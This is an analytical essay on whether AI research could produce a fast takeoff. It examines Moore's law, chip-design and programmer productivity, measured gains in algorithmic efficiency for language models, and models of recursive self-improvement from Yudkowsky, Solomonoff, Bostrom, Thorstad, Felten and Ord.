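If Moore's law needed research effort to grow by 6.7% a year, it would have slowed down without that growth. How much can be estimated from two simplifying assumptions. Research becomes harder as the technology advances, whatever the date, and twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If a constant doubling time needs research effort to grow at a continuous yearly rate *h*, then holding the effort constant gives:

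doubling time after *t* years = original doubling time × (1 + *ht*)

For chips, *h* is 0.067 and the original doubling time is two years. With constant effort, progress would slow considerably but never stop. The doubling time would be about four years after 15 years and about six after 30. A thousandfold gain, or ten doublings, would take 42 years instead of 20, or 34 years with the eightfold estimate of the rise in research effort.

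This also gives a rough estimate of the research effort a fast takeoff would need. To do those 42 years of work in a week, the field would need about 2,200 times as much effort as it had at the start. If research productivity didn't fall, it would still need about 1,040 times as much. The fall in productivity therefore roughly doubles the effort needed, and most of the increase comes from having only a week. If the takeoff lasted two years, 21 times the starting effort would be enough.

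These multiples are optimistic because thousands of times as many researchers would duplicate one another's work and wait for the same experiments. They also leave out manufacturing.

In a field with steeper diminishing returns, the fall in productivity would dominate. Each doubling of the economy's TFP requires six times as much research effort as the one before, so achieving the tenth doubling at the same pace would take about ten million times the effort of the first. Falling research productivity is thus a modest obstacle to a takeoff if AI research resembles chip research, and an overwhelming one if it resembles research across the whole economy.

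### Chip designers and their tools

The chip industry also kept estimates of designers' productivity. In 1997 SEMATECH, a research consortium of chip makers, warned that manufacturing was improving much faster than design. *Why the design productivity gap never happened* (Foster 2013) recounts that manufacturing capability was growing by about 40% a year, which doubles it in 2.1 years, and design capability by about 20%, which doubles it in 3.8 years.

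The industry called the difference the design productivity gap. At those rates the gap doubles every four and a half years, so by 2013 designing a chip that used every available transistor would have taken 12 times as much labour as in 1997.

The 20% includes the contribution of automated design tools, so it does not measure the growth of unaided human skill. These tools turn a description of what a chip should do into a layout of components and wires, and check the result for errors. ITRS's *Design* (2003), a chapter of the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors, counts tools, libraries of components and working methods together as design technology. Even with this help, a designer's output doubled only about half as often as the number of available transistors.

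Industry associations from Europe, Asia and the United States drew up the roadmap together, and more than 800 people contributed to the 2001 edition. The roadmap measured progress in nodes, or generations of manufacturing. Kahng, a computer scientist who worked on it, writes that dimensions usually shrink by a factor of 0.7 from one node to the next (Kahng 2002). Shrinking both the length and width of a transistor by this factor halves its area, so a chip of the same size can hold twice as many transistors.

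Designers would therefore have needed to double their productivity with each node to keep up. The 2001 edition of ITRS projected the effect of productivity rising by only 42% per node. After five nodes, a chip would hold 32 times as many transistors, but a team of constant size could design only about six times as many in the same time, so it could fill less than a fifth of the chip with new logic. The rest would be memory, which repeats one simple pattern, and logic from earlier designs.

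In *Design Technology Productivity in the DSM Era*, Kahng argued that toolmakers were also slow to deliver what designers needed, and that the industry could close the design gap only by first making toolmakers more productive. The industry had not found it easy to build better tools for making tools, which would be a small example of research speeding up further research.

According to Foster, the industry never felt the effects of the gap. SEMATECH's growth rates could still have been right, because companies could work around slow design, for example by reusing ready-made blocks. The trade site SemiWiki notes that the roadmap's experts already expected such reuse to help. But ITRS (2007) still called the cost of design the greatest threat to the roadmap, with design costs routinely reaching tens of millions of dollars for a chip whose one-off manufacturing costs were in the millions.

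ITRS's *2001 Design* (2001) puts manufacturing cycles at weeks, and design and verification cycles at months or years, with much more uncertainty. The 2007 edition repeats this almost word for word. If designers' productivity grew 20% a year, it would have tripled between the two editions. Designers seem to have used the gain mainly to design more complicated chips rather than to finish much sooner. A takeoff needs shorter cycles, so growth in output per engineer can overstate progress towards a takeoff.

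### Programmers

Software has no unit of output as convenient as the transistor, so programmers' productivity is much less well documented. Counting lines of code is misleading, because a better language lets a programmer do the same job in fewer lines. Fred Brooks, who had managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system, collected evidence in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) suggesting that programmers write about the same number of statements a year in any language. A high-level language, in which each statement does more, could raise their productivity as much as fivefold. If programmers had made that gain over a decade, their productivity would have doubled every 4.3 years, slightly slower than that of chip designers.

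Brooks argued in "No Silver Bullet" (1986) that no single development in technology or management would bring a tenfold improvement in software productivity within a decade, which would mean doubling every three years. He divided the difficulties of programming into accidental ones, such as slow computers and awkward languages, and essential ones, such as working out exactly what a complicated program should do. Tools remove accidental difficulties, so if essential work takes up half of a programmer's time, even a tool that made everything else instantaneous would only double output. A tenfold gain is possible only if at least nine-tenths of the work is accidental, and Brooks thought earlier advances had already removed too much of the accidental work for that to be true.

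Brooks returned to the question in 1995 and concluded that his prediction had held. But the prediction only concerned single methods. Five separate improvements of 60% each would together give a tenfold gain, and he expected steady progress of this kind.

Brooks also considered AI, mainly the expert systems of the 1980s, which applied rules collected from human specialists. He thought they could give programmers useful advice but would not remove the essential difficulty. His argument limits the gains from any tool that leaves the essential work to people, however fast it does the rest, but not the gains from an AI that can do the essential work itself.

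## How fast have algorithms improved?

Better algorithms can run on existing chips, so software can improve without a new factory. A takeoff lasting only weeks would have to rely mostly on software improvements, so past progress in algorithms is more relevant to it than past progress in chips.

Algorithmic efficiency is how little computation a program needs to reach a fixed level of performance. Suppose an AI company has enough chips for a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and its researchers find a method that gets the same result with a quarter of the operations. Efficiency has risen fourfold, so a model trained with the full 10<sup>26</sup> operations will now perform as well as one that took 4 × 10<sup>26</sup> with the old method. The larger figure is the run's effective compute, which is physical computation multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. If the company also doubled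 its chips, effective compute would reach 8 × 10<sup>26</sup>.

### Solvers and textbook algorithms

In *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, Grace (2013) compared gains from software and hardware in chess and Go programs, physics simulations, factoring, some forms of machine learning, and two kinds of solver for logic and planning problems. Grace found that software had contributed roughly 50–100% as much as hardware, mostly through small improvements, and that progress was fairly smooth over the years. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published the report to inform the debate about an intelligence explosion.

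*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) reports that Grace considered these estimates optimistic, partly because problems that improve quickly attract more attention. For example, AI Impacts notes that people singled out mixed integer programming, a type of planning software, after it had already improved a great deal, and that other optimisation problems have improved less consistently.

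Progress slowed even for the successful solvers. According to a review in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), software improvements alone made successive versions of CPLEX, a commercial solver, more than 1,000 times faster on one class of problem between 1988 and 1995, doubling its speed about every eight months. Between about 2001 and 2020, better algorithms made solvers only nine times faster on ordinary linear problems and 50 times faster on mixed integer ones. Those gains imply doubling times of 6 and 3.4 years, respectively.

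In *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, Sherry and Thompson (2021) studied every problem that 57 textbooks treated as important, rather than choosing problems themselves. This gave them 113 families of algorithms, each for a single problem such as sorting a list. They counted an advance only if it reduced the number of steps needed in the worst case as the problem grew large. The average family had 1.44 such advances after its first algorithm, and nearly half showed little or no improvement. But 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year on average, usually because a practical method had replaced one that was far too slow to use.

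The gains were also larger for larger problems. The median family improved by 6% a year for problems with a thousand items, 15% for a million and 28% for a billion, or doubling times of 12, 5 and 2.8 years. In nearest-neighbour search, which finds the stored item most similar to a given one, the total gain was 15-fold for a hundred items and about four-million-fold for a hundred million.

Progress on these problems has slowed since the 1970s, when researchers improved 34% of the families then known. Some algorithms may already be optimal, in which case even a much faster researcher could not improve them.

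Grace found smooth improvement in programs such as chess engines and solvers, while Sherry and Thompson found rare, large jumps in algorithms for textbook problems. The results probably differ because a chess engine or solver combines many small tricks, whereas a textbook algorithm improves only when someone finds a fundamentally better method. AI training is more like a solver, though a few improvements to it have been much larger than the rest.

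### Neural networks

Hernandez and Brown retrained popular image-recognition models to measure how much computation each needed to match AlexNet, the leading model of 2012. By 2019 the computation needed had fallen 44-fold, so efficiency had doubled about every 15 months. That is faster than Moore's law but slower than DNA sequencing, for which OpenAI gives a doubling time of ten months. In machine translation, a 2017 model matched a 2014 one with 61 times less computation, or six doublings in three years.

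For language models, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues collected published results on 231 models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted an equation to them. It predicts a model's loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next piece of text:

loss = A / (N × e<sup>aY</sup>)<sup>α</sup> + B / (D × e<sup>bY</sup>)<sup>β</sup>

N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), D is the amount of training text, and Y is the number of years since a reference date. The other letters are constants. Without the terms in Y, this is an ordinary scaling law, in which larger models and more text reduce the loss. With those terms, reaching the same loss takes fewer parameters and less text each year. Training computation is proportional to N × D, so efficiency grows at a rate of a + b and doubles every ln 2 / (a + b) years. The best fit gave a doubling time of 8.4 months, with a 95%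 confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues extrapolated from several versions of the equation to estimate that efficiency rose about 22,000-fold between 2014 and 2023, while physical compute rose about a millionfold. But no efficiency gain in their data reached 10,000-fold.

The equation also assumes that all developers have equally good algorithms at any given time. Developers with more computing power may also have better methods, which makes the effects of the two hard to separate. The economist Parker Whitfill has argued that correcting for this could reduce the estimated progress by roughly a factor of ten. The other questionable assumption is that an improvement helps small and large models equally.

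### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

More recent estimates are mostly higher, but no more certain. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 38 tests into a single capability score. They used Meta's Llama models, which come in several sizes trained the same way, to estimate how much the score rises with compute, and attributed the remaining improvement to better algorithms and data. Their central estimate is that the compute needed for a given score falls sixfold a year. The estimate is fourfold using Llama 2 and twentyfold using Llama 3.1, and the full range is from no improvement to fiftyfold.

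Anson Ho, the lead author of both studies, gives a personal best guess of tenfold a year in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. This guess includes post-training, the further training that turns a text-predicting model into a useful assistant or problem solver. As a reason for doubt, Ho notes that tenfold a year would make DeepSeek-V3, which came out almost six years after GPT-2, about a million times more efficient, yet the two designs do not look that different. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses a lower range of two- to sixfold a year, from a 2024 study.

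The highest estimates measure how quickly developers catch up with existing capabilities. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the least training compute needed to reach each level of capability and finds that it halves every two months.

Developers can catch up with little compute through distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's performance with 3% of the training compute, but someone had to train the larger model first. Some studies try to exclude distilled models and still find very fast progress, so distillation cannot fully explain it.

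*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) reports that the compute needed to reach modest capabilities fell by as much as 8,000-fold. At the frontier, training compute grew nearly 5,000-fold, while algorithmic improvements shared by all developers contributed only a factor of 7.5. A takeoff requires going beyond the best existing model, so the 8,000-fold figure probably overstates the relevant pace of algorithmic progress.

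The efficiency of running trained models also matters, because it determines how many automated researchers a fixed stock of chips can run. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates from the prices of openly available models that algorithms improve this efficiency about threefold a year. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, accepts the figure but attributes most of the improvement to distillation.

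### Gains that grow with scale

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to identify the inventions behind the 22,000-fold gain. They took a small modern language model, undid its improvements one at a time, and measured how much more computation it then needed. For most of the improvements, the increase was less than a factor of two.

If their individual gains had multiplied, the changes would have made the model 21.7 times as efficient as an LSTM, the leading type of language model before 2017. The actual gain was 7.9-fold because the improvements overlapped. Including published estimates for better data and other changes that the team did not test brought the total to 76-fold, still 290 times smaller than 22,000.

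They found most of the missing gain when they compared models at different scales. The Transformer, introduced in 2017 and now the basis of most language models, needed 7.9 times less computation than an LSTM to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. They estimate that at 1.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations, the scale they use for 2023, the switch to Transformers reduced the computation needed by a factor of 352.

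Another change brought larger gains at large scale. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI recommended using extra compute mainly to make models larger. DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study showed that the amount of training text should grow as fast as model size. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that this correction improved efficiency 3.7-fold, and that everything else they counted besides the Transformer improved it 2.6-fold. With the Transformer included, the total gain is about 3,360-fold over 11 years, or 2.1-fold a year. The Transformer and Chinchilla account for 88% of that gain on a logarithmic scale. For a model trained with only 10<sup>16</sup> operations, the total gain over the same period might be 20-fold.

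These figures rest on a long extrapolation. The LSTM experiments used fewer than 10<sup>17</sup> operations, about 100,000 times less than the scale at which the 352-fold gain is supposed to appear. A small error in the measured trend would change the result considerably.

If the finding is right, efficiency can seem to improve without any new inventions. Suppose developers keep training the same kind of modern Transformer with more compute each year. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that its advantage over an LSTM would grow by about 63% a year, doubling every 17 months, while its advantage over a plainer Transformer would stay at a factor of two. Part of the measured progress in algorithms may therefore come from growth in computing capacity.

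### If compute stays fixed

The part of this progress that depends on scale would stop in a takeoff on fixed hardware. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) estimates the rest of the gain found by Gundlach and colleagues at only about 9% a year, which would double efficiency every eight years. This figure is too low for software progress as a whole, because it leaves out better data and everything invented after 2023. It is also much lower than the other estimates Tadepalli considers, and this disagreement is the largest source of uncertainty about whether AI research could sustain its own acceleration.

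Two experiments measured progress more directly, at a fixed small scale. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained models that combined designs and text collections from different years between 2019 and 2025, using up to 10<sup>19</sup> operations. Better data contributed a factor of 12.0 and better designs a factor of 3.7. Design and data together improved by 57% a year from 2019 to 2025.

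*Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (Gundlach, 2026) uses a public contest in which contestants train a small model to a set standard as fast as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. Although contestants cannot change the data, efficiency has improved by about 61% a year since GPT-2 appeared in 2019. Most records beat the previous one by a modest amount, and some of the tricks probably don't work on larger models.

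| What improved | Years | Gain per year | Doubling time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median textbook algorithm, a million items | Since first algorithm | 15% | 5 years | Sherry and Thompson |
| Image recognition | 2012–2019 | 72% | 15 months | Hernandez and Brown |
| Language models, scale ignored | 2012–2023 | 2.7-fold | 8 months | Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues |
| Language models, as compute grew | 2012–2023 | 2.1-fold | 11 months | Gundlach and colleagues |
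| Language models, 10<sup>16</sup> operations | 2012–2023 | 31% | 2.5 years | Gundlach and colleagues |
| Small models, data and design | 2019–2025 | 57% | 18 months | Patel and Han |
| Small models, fixed data | 2019–2026 | 61% | 17 months | Gundlach |
| Compute for a given capability score | To 2025 | 6-fold | 5 months | Ho, Denain and colleagues |
| Catching up with earlier models | To 2025 | 60-fold | 2 months | MIRI |

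Efficiency in the two small-scale experiments doubled about every 18 months. At that rate, progress would have to speed up 780-fold to produce a thousandfold gain in a week. At Anson Ho's figure of tenfold a year, it would have to speed up 157-fold.

The small experiments probably miss some gains that matter at the frontier. Many inventions mainly make very large training runs possible, for example by keeping them stable, and don't help small ones. On the other hand, Patel and Han suspect that careful data selection helps small models more than large ones. Most of the text collections they tested are also selections from the same finite body of web pages, so better filtering will eventually stop helping.

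Frontier models have also improved without more training compute. OpenAI's GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, according to an analysis listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, but scored much higher on the combined scale of Ho, Denain and colleagues. OpenAI had put more effort into post-training, which the small-scale experiments do not cover.

The AI's discoveries would determine how strictly fixed compute limits a takeoff. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme case in which better algorithms help only until they make full use of the available training compute. Even brilliant new algorithms would then have little effect until developers had more chips.

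But developers already have very large amounts of compute, so an invention that works best at that scale could deliver its full benefit in the first training run that uses it. If developers had still been using LSTMs in 2023, the Transformer would have given them a gain of several hundredfold without any new hardware. Gundlach and colleagues' result is stronger evidence against steady rapid progress on fixed chips than against a single large jump.

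Finding such an invention could be slow, because a change that helps only at large scale may look useless in a small experiment. Anson Ho thinks big gains at fixed compute are probably hard to find, since researchers would otherwise have found them already, though better data might be a way around this. Ho still sees about a 15% chance of 100,000-fold software progress within a year of automating AI research, which would mean a doubling about every three weeks.

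### Has any jump been both large and general?

The largest recorded improvements are narrow. The obvious way to build optimal binary search trees, which arrange data for fast lookup, takes exponentially many steps. In 1971, Donald Knuth found a practical method, and Hu and Tucker found a much faster one the same year. The gain was enormous for large trees, but it applied only to this problem. Some improvements don't help in practice. Sherry and Thompson reported in 2021 that nobody had implemented the record-holding methods for multiplying matrices, because they are faster only for impractically large matrices.

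The Transformer is the best example of a jump that was both large and general. It spread from translation to nearly all language modelling, and then widely into image recognition. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimate that it reduced the compute needed for a given level of performance 7.2-fold, with a range of 3.3 to 46, while Gundlach and colleagues estimate 77-fold at the scale of 2017. The higher figure is 6.3 doublings, close to the hundredfold gain at the low end of Yudkowsky's scenario, but needing 77 times less compute does not make a model 77 times as capable.

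The Transformer appeared in 2017, 20 years after the LSTM and after several years of research on neural translation. GPT-2, an early large Transformer, followed in 2019. By Gundlach and colleagues' figures, developers then took until 2023 to build up enough compute for the Transformer to yield a gain of hundreds of times.

Chinchilla's correction was equally general within language modelling but much smaller, and nobody noticed the mistake for two years. A large field can therefore overlook a severalfold gain that needs no new hardware, which is some evidence that a better researcher could find other such gains.

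Developers adopted reasoning models much faster. These models work through a problem at length before answering, and OpenAI released the first in September 2024. Epoch AI estimates that on some tests they were as big an improvement as the Transformer, equivalent to roughly ten times as much training compute in science and mathematics. They also cost more to run. The Chinese company DeepSeek had a comparable model within months, and every model that set a new high on the combined capability scale over the following year was a reasoning model. Even this improvement took months to spread, and each developer had to train new models to benefit from it.

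## Were computers already helping to improve computers?

Engineers have used computers to design better computers for decades, so one kind of recursive self-improvement already exists. It has produced steady doubling in computing capacity but no takeoff. Some critics of fast takeoff conclude that further feedback of this kind will produce similar growth. Yudkowsky answers that the loop lacked an essential part, because the people designing the computers did not think any faster.

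Tim Tyler, who often commented on Yudkowsky's posts, sided with the critics. In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky (2008) summed up Tyler's view as "chip engineers use computers now, so Moore's Law is already recursive!" Tyler replied that he hadn't put it that way but would happily defend the idea. He argued more broadly that Intel's chips may do little for Intel's engineers directly, but they help people around the world write design software, build monitors and publish useful things online, all of which the engineers use. Tyler thought that culture and machines had been improving each other like this throughout history, and that this was why technology advanced steadily. If so, anyone who expects a sudden acceleration when computers start to help with research is counting the same feedback twice.

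### Old and new computers at Intel

Yudkowsky proposed testing how strong a feedback loop is by changing the amount accumulated so far and seeing whether the growth rate changes. He gave the example of a bond investor who unexpectedly receives $10,000. The investor will earn more each year from then on if they reinvest half of every windfall, but not if they buy one $100 bond a year whatever happens.

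In 2008, Yudkowsky imagined that Intel's engineers could use only computers from 1998, or that they received computers from 2018 in sealed boxes, with technology they could use but not copy. If computing power drove Moore's law, the old computers would slow it drastically and the new ones would make it several times faster. He guessed that "not all that much happens" in either case, and that the doubling time might be 19 months with the old computers or 17 with the new ones, instead of 18. As far as he knew, Intel spent little on its own computing compared with salaries and factories.

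He also said that he had never worked at Intel and was ready to be corrected. Jed, a commenter who had run an AI lab in Intel's process engineering area, thought the guess was wrong. Intel's engineers relied on simulations to find a chip's critical paths, the chains of signals that limit its speed, and better simulations let them work with smaller safety margins. Jed estimated that computers from ten years in the future would let the engineers finish a design cycle hundreds of times faster. Design cycles had stayed about the same length only because chips had become hundreds of times more complex, which used up the extra computing power.

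But Jed did not expect Moore's law to run hundreds of times faster. The number of transistors on a chip depends on the manufacturing process, and developing a new process takes many physical experiments that a faster computer cannot shorten. Jed cautiously assumed that this work would not speed up at all. It might have sped up a little, since one of his colleagues had written software to watch a working chip through an electron microscope, and used it to find serious manufacturing faults that nobody else could diagnose. With so much more computing power, designers would probably have tried more radical designs with the same number of transistors.

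Yudkowsky told Jed he hadn't known how heavily chip design depended on simulating physics. So Tyler was right that computers contributed a great deal, but Yudkowsky may still have been right that better computers would not have changed the doubling time much.

The reason matters for a takeoff, though, because AI systems doing the research could remove the obstacle if slow human thinking held Moore's law back, but faster thinking would not help for long if the obstacle was physical experiments. If a chip takes nine months to design and its manufacturing process then takes another nine months to develop, cutting the design work to one day would only shorten the cycle from 18 months to about nine. Brooks described the same limit for programming tools. Thorstad (2022), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, applies it to recursive self-improvement in general, and finds it implausible that every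 slow step would speed up at once.

Yudkowsky later argued that human thinking is the slowest step in most fields. Most laboratories close overnight so that researchers can sleep, which would make no sense if they were waiting for their instruments. But in astronomy and particle physics, teams schedule every minute on the equipment, so astronomers who thought twice as fast would get no more telescope time. This is good evidence about which step is slowest now, but much weaker evidence about what would happen if researchers thought a thousand times faster, because a laboratory that closes for half of the day can only double its use of the equipment before it needs more. Yudkowsky accepts that building better instruments takes longer than rewriting an algorithm, and that this could hold up a fast takeoff.

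### Researchers who run on their own chips

The other part of Yudkowsky's reply doesn't depend on how much computers helped Intel. He imagined a second Intel whose engineers are software running on the chips they make. If they received chips six doublings ahead of their own, they would think 64 times as fast and make progress 64 times as fast by the calendar, while human engineers given the same chips would only have better tools.

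Past growth isn't enough to predict what would happen at the second Intel. Computing speed might double every 18 months of calendar time, or for every 18 months that researchers spend thinking and experimenting. With human researchers these are the same thing, so every measurement of Moore's law fits both descriptions equally well. The two would differ only if the researchers sped up, which had never happened in the decades that Tyler's loop had been running.

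Yudkowsky also wrote the argument as an equation. Let *y* be the total thinking time that researchers have had, and let computing speed be *e<sup>y</sup>* in suitable units. For humans, thinking time is the same as calendar time *t*, so computing speed grows as *e<sup>t</sup>*, an ordinary exponential. For researchers who run on the computers, thinking time passes at the speed of the computers:

dy/dt = e<sup>y</sup>, which gives y = −ln(C − t)

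This becomes infinite at date C. It is the continuous form of the series in which doublings take 18 months, then 9, then 4.5.

The same speedup shortens delays caused by problems that thought can solve. If researchers ran 64 times as fast as humans, a problem that took ten years of thinking would stall progress for about eight weeks. This result depends on Yudkowsky's assumption that the whole economy ran on the chips, so that robots, sensors, factories, investors and customers all sped up together and no step stayed slow. Hanson objected that the model was extremely stark and left out the usual parts of even the simplest growth models. Yudkowsky agreed that it was unrealistic. He meant it only to show how much more a feedback loop can do when it includes the researchers.

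Yudkowsky had once put a similar question to Kurzweil, whose chart showed Moore's law continuing at the same pace even after a $1,000 computer had become a billion times as powerful as a human brain. Kurzweil answered, on the spot, that superintelligent machines would keep Moore's law going. For the doubling time to stay the same, chips would have to become harder to improve at the same rate as the machines doing the research became more capable. This is possible, but Yudkowsky saw no reason to expect it.

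### Solomonoff's infinity point

The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff had worked on this kind of feedback more than twenty years earlier. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, gives a simple version. AI researchers take over the work of keeping Moore's law going, and each doubling of computing speed makes them twice as fast. If the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year, the next six months, and so on:

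2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... = 4 years

This is the 18-month series with a longer first doubling. Like that series, it reaches infinity by a fixed date only if the doubling time has no minimum.

The original model, which Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, set out, is slower and more detailed. It adds more researchers instead of making them faster. Solomonoff let *c* be the size of the computer science community, counting both people and AI systems, and *x* the computing power that a dollar buys. Both start at 1. *R* is yearly spending on AI, and a value of 1 would buy, in one year and at the starting price, as much capacity as the whole human community has. Then:

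dc/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = Ac

In Solomonoff's model, money buys artificial researchers, and the percentage rate at which computing gets cheaper is proportional to the number of researchers. He set A at 0.173 so that human researchers alone would halve the cost of computing every four years, roughly the rate he saw in 1985.

For any positive R, the community becomes infinite in a finite time, which is about 4.6 years if R is 1, 11 years if R is 0.1 and 21.5 years if R is 0.01. Spending a hundredth as much therefore makes this take less than five times as long. When R is 0.1, the community reaches 100 times its original size about six weeks before it becomes infinite, when the cost of computing is halving every two weeks. So this model includes a takeoff lasting weeks, but only after a decade of slower growth.

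Solomonoff warned that infinities in science usually mean the equations have stopped being valid. He was least sure that computing would keep getting cheaper, because past price drops had required radically new technologies, such as the transistor and the integrated circuit. He still thought a hundredfold expansion within the 11 years very likely. He compared this to relativity, aeroplanes, lasers, nuclear power and digital computers all arriving in a single year. He estimated that the 11 years could start in about 2025, when the hardware for 10,000 artificial researchers would be cheap enough.

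### The effort behind Moore's law

Solomonoff assumed that a research community of fixed size would keep halving costs every four years. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) contains a similar assumption, which Thorstad criticises. In Bostrom's model, the rate of progress is the effort put into improving AI divided by "recalcitrance", the effort needed for each unit of improvement. He supposes that roughly constant effort has doubled the capability of AI every 18 months. A system that gained one unit in the first 18 months would then gain two in the next 18 and four in the 18 after that, so the effort per unit must have halved each time. If AI also contributes effort in proportion to its own capability, growth becomes hyperbolic. According to Thorstad's account of the model, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, passes a thousand times its starting level by 17.9 months and becomes infinite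 at 18.

Thorstad objects that the research effort behind Moore's law was never constant. Bloom and colleagues found that it rose 18-fold, and without that increase chips would have improved much more slowly.

This correction is sound, but it makes little difference to models of this type. By Bloom and colleagues' figures, each doubling of the number of transistors took about 14% more effort than the one before but added twice as many transistors. The effort per added transistor therefore fell by 43%, instead of the 50% that Bostrom's assumption implies. In the four-year series, each doubling would take 57% as long as the one before, and the series would end after about 4.7 years instead of four.

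Growth would instead slow down if AI were as hard to improve as the economy's total factor productivity, for which each doubling took six times as much effort as the one before. Researchers who became twice as fast with each doubling would then need two years for the first, six for the next and 18 for the one after. Growth speeds up only if each doubling takes less than twice as much effort as the one before. Chips are well below that threshold, so their growth would be explosive if research effort were all that mattered. But as Thorstad also notes, a new chip factory now costs billions of dollars, and faster researchers would still need someone to build it.

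His other, more damaging objection to Bostrom is that Moore's law measures hardware, not intelligence. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. Bostrom's feedback requires more capable researchers, and transistor counts don't measure their ability.

The four-year series partly avoids this problem, because it needs only faster researchers, and a program runs faster on a faster processor. But adding transistors no longer makes processors much faster at running one step after another. Yudkowsky noted in 2013 that this speed had hardly increased since 2004. By then he no longer expected Moore's law to play much of a role in an intelligence explosion.

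### Chess ratings and the choice of scale

In 2010, one of Yudkowsky's critics proposed a general rule that every doubling of resources adds about the same amount of capability. The critic had added half a megabyte of memory to an Amiga in the late 1980s and 2,048 megabytes to a Dell PC about twenty years later. The later upgrade was some 4,000 times larger, but each doubled the machine's memory, and they seemed about equally useful. Chess programs, rockets and animal brains appeared to follow the same rule. Programming did too, since a programmer can do much more in two days than in one, but hardly any more in 366 days than in 365.

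The critic also applied the rule to chip design. If each generation of chips takes twice as much computing power to design as the last, faster computers only keep design times from getting longer. This agrees with Jed's report that design cycles stayed the same length as chips became more complex. It is a good explanation of why the existing loop produced steady growth.

The computer scientist Edward Felten made a more formal version of the argument in 2018 on the blog of Princeton's centre for technology policy, CITP. In chess, a player whose Elo rating is 100 points above an opponent's should win about 64% of the time. The ratings of chess programs rose in nearly a straight line for more than 30 years, while computing capacity and algorithms improved exponentially. Felten asked what would happen if machine design were like chess, so that exponential improvement in a machine's intelligence,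 *I*, gave only linear improvement in its ability to design other machines. The simplest equation of this kind is dI/dt = log I. Under this equation, intelligence after a time T has grown roughly in proportion to T log T, which is barely faster than a straight line. Felten considered such diminishing returns very plausible but did not claim to know that they apply to machine design.

Other areas show the same pattern as chess. Thorstad cites a 2022 survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential growth in computing power produced linear gains in Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil reservoir modelling.

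But whether progress is linear or exponential can depend on the scale. As Ord explains, an Elo rating is a logarithm of a player's strength, which is defined so that the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds that one will beat the other. A gain of 400 points multiplies the odds by ten, and a gain of 120 points doubles them. If a program gains 50 points a year, its rating rises linearly, but its odds against a fixed opponent double every 2.4 years.

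A comparison by Yudkowsky shows how much a few hundred chess rating points can matter. IBM's Deep Blue was rated about 2,700 and performed 11.8 billion operations a second. The later program Deep Rybka 3 was rated 3,202 and performed only 2.4 billion, about a fifth as many. Its rating was less than 20% higher, but the difference implies odds of about 18 to 1 in its favour.

The critic's rule has the same ambiguity, since the "same" gain could mean the same number of points or the same percentage. When other commenters pressed the point, the critic chose percentages. That makes the argument much weaker, because the rule then permits an explosion if the factor is large enough. If every doubling of capability multiplies the rate of progress by the same factor, capability grows exponentially when the factor is exactly two and reaches infinity at a finite date when it is larger.

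Felten's assumption can also lead to opposite conclusions. In his equation, the logarithm of a machine's intelligence is the amount added to its intelligence in each unit of time. If that amount is instead added to the machine's rating, which is itself the logarithm of its strength A, the equation becomes dA/dt = A log A. Ord shows that this growth is doubly exponential, which is faster than any ordinary exponential, though it never reaches infinity. In both cases, exponential improvement in the input brings linear improvement in the output. We can't tell from the chess record which equation suits machine design, because a chess program's rating measures how well it plays, not how well it could design a successor.

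Some results don't depend on the scale. Ord points out that if a quantity grows past every limit before some date, so does its logarithm. People who disagree about whether to use ratings or odds can therefore still agree about whether growth becomes infinite. This fails for scales that have a maximum. For example, if the average time between a system's mistakes becomes infinite, its reliability reaches only 100%.

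If a takeoff stops short of infinity, how fast it looks depends on the scale used to measure intelligence. For example, the same gain in chess-playing strength can be described as a thousandfold increase or as 1,200 rating points, and neither number shows how much sooner the next improvement will arrive. It would be more useful to measure how long each generation of AI takes to produce the next, which doesn't require a scale of intelligence.

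### Human evolution as a precedent

Yudkowsky doubts that any single law covers chess, chips, scientific papers and economic growth, since some of these grew linearly and others exponentially. He thinks we can still learn something from each about the returns on a particular kind of investment. He looks for evidence about the returns on better minds in human evolution, in which the brains themselves changed.

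The human cortex is about four times as large as a chimpanzee's, and the prefrontal part about six times, but humans get far more than four times as much done. Evolution also didn't need longer and longer for each advance. *Homo erectus* took roughly 1.8 million years to become *Homo sapiens*, less time than the earlier step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. Yudkowsky argues that if intelligence had become steeply harder to improve, the later step should have taken much longer. Other species should also have had time to catch up with the most intelligent one, as they have with poisons, which millions of species have without any one dominating.

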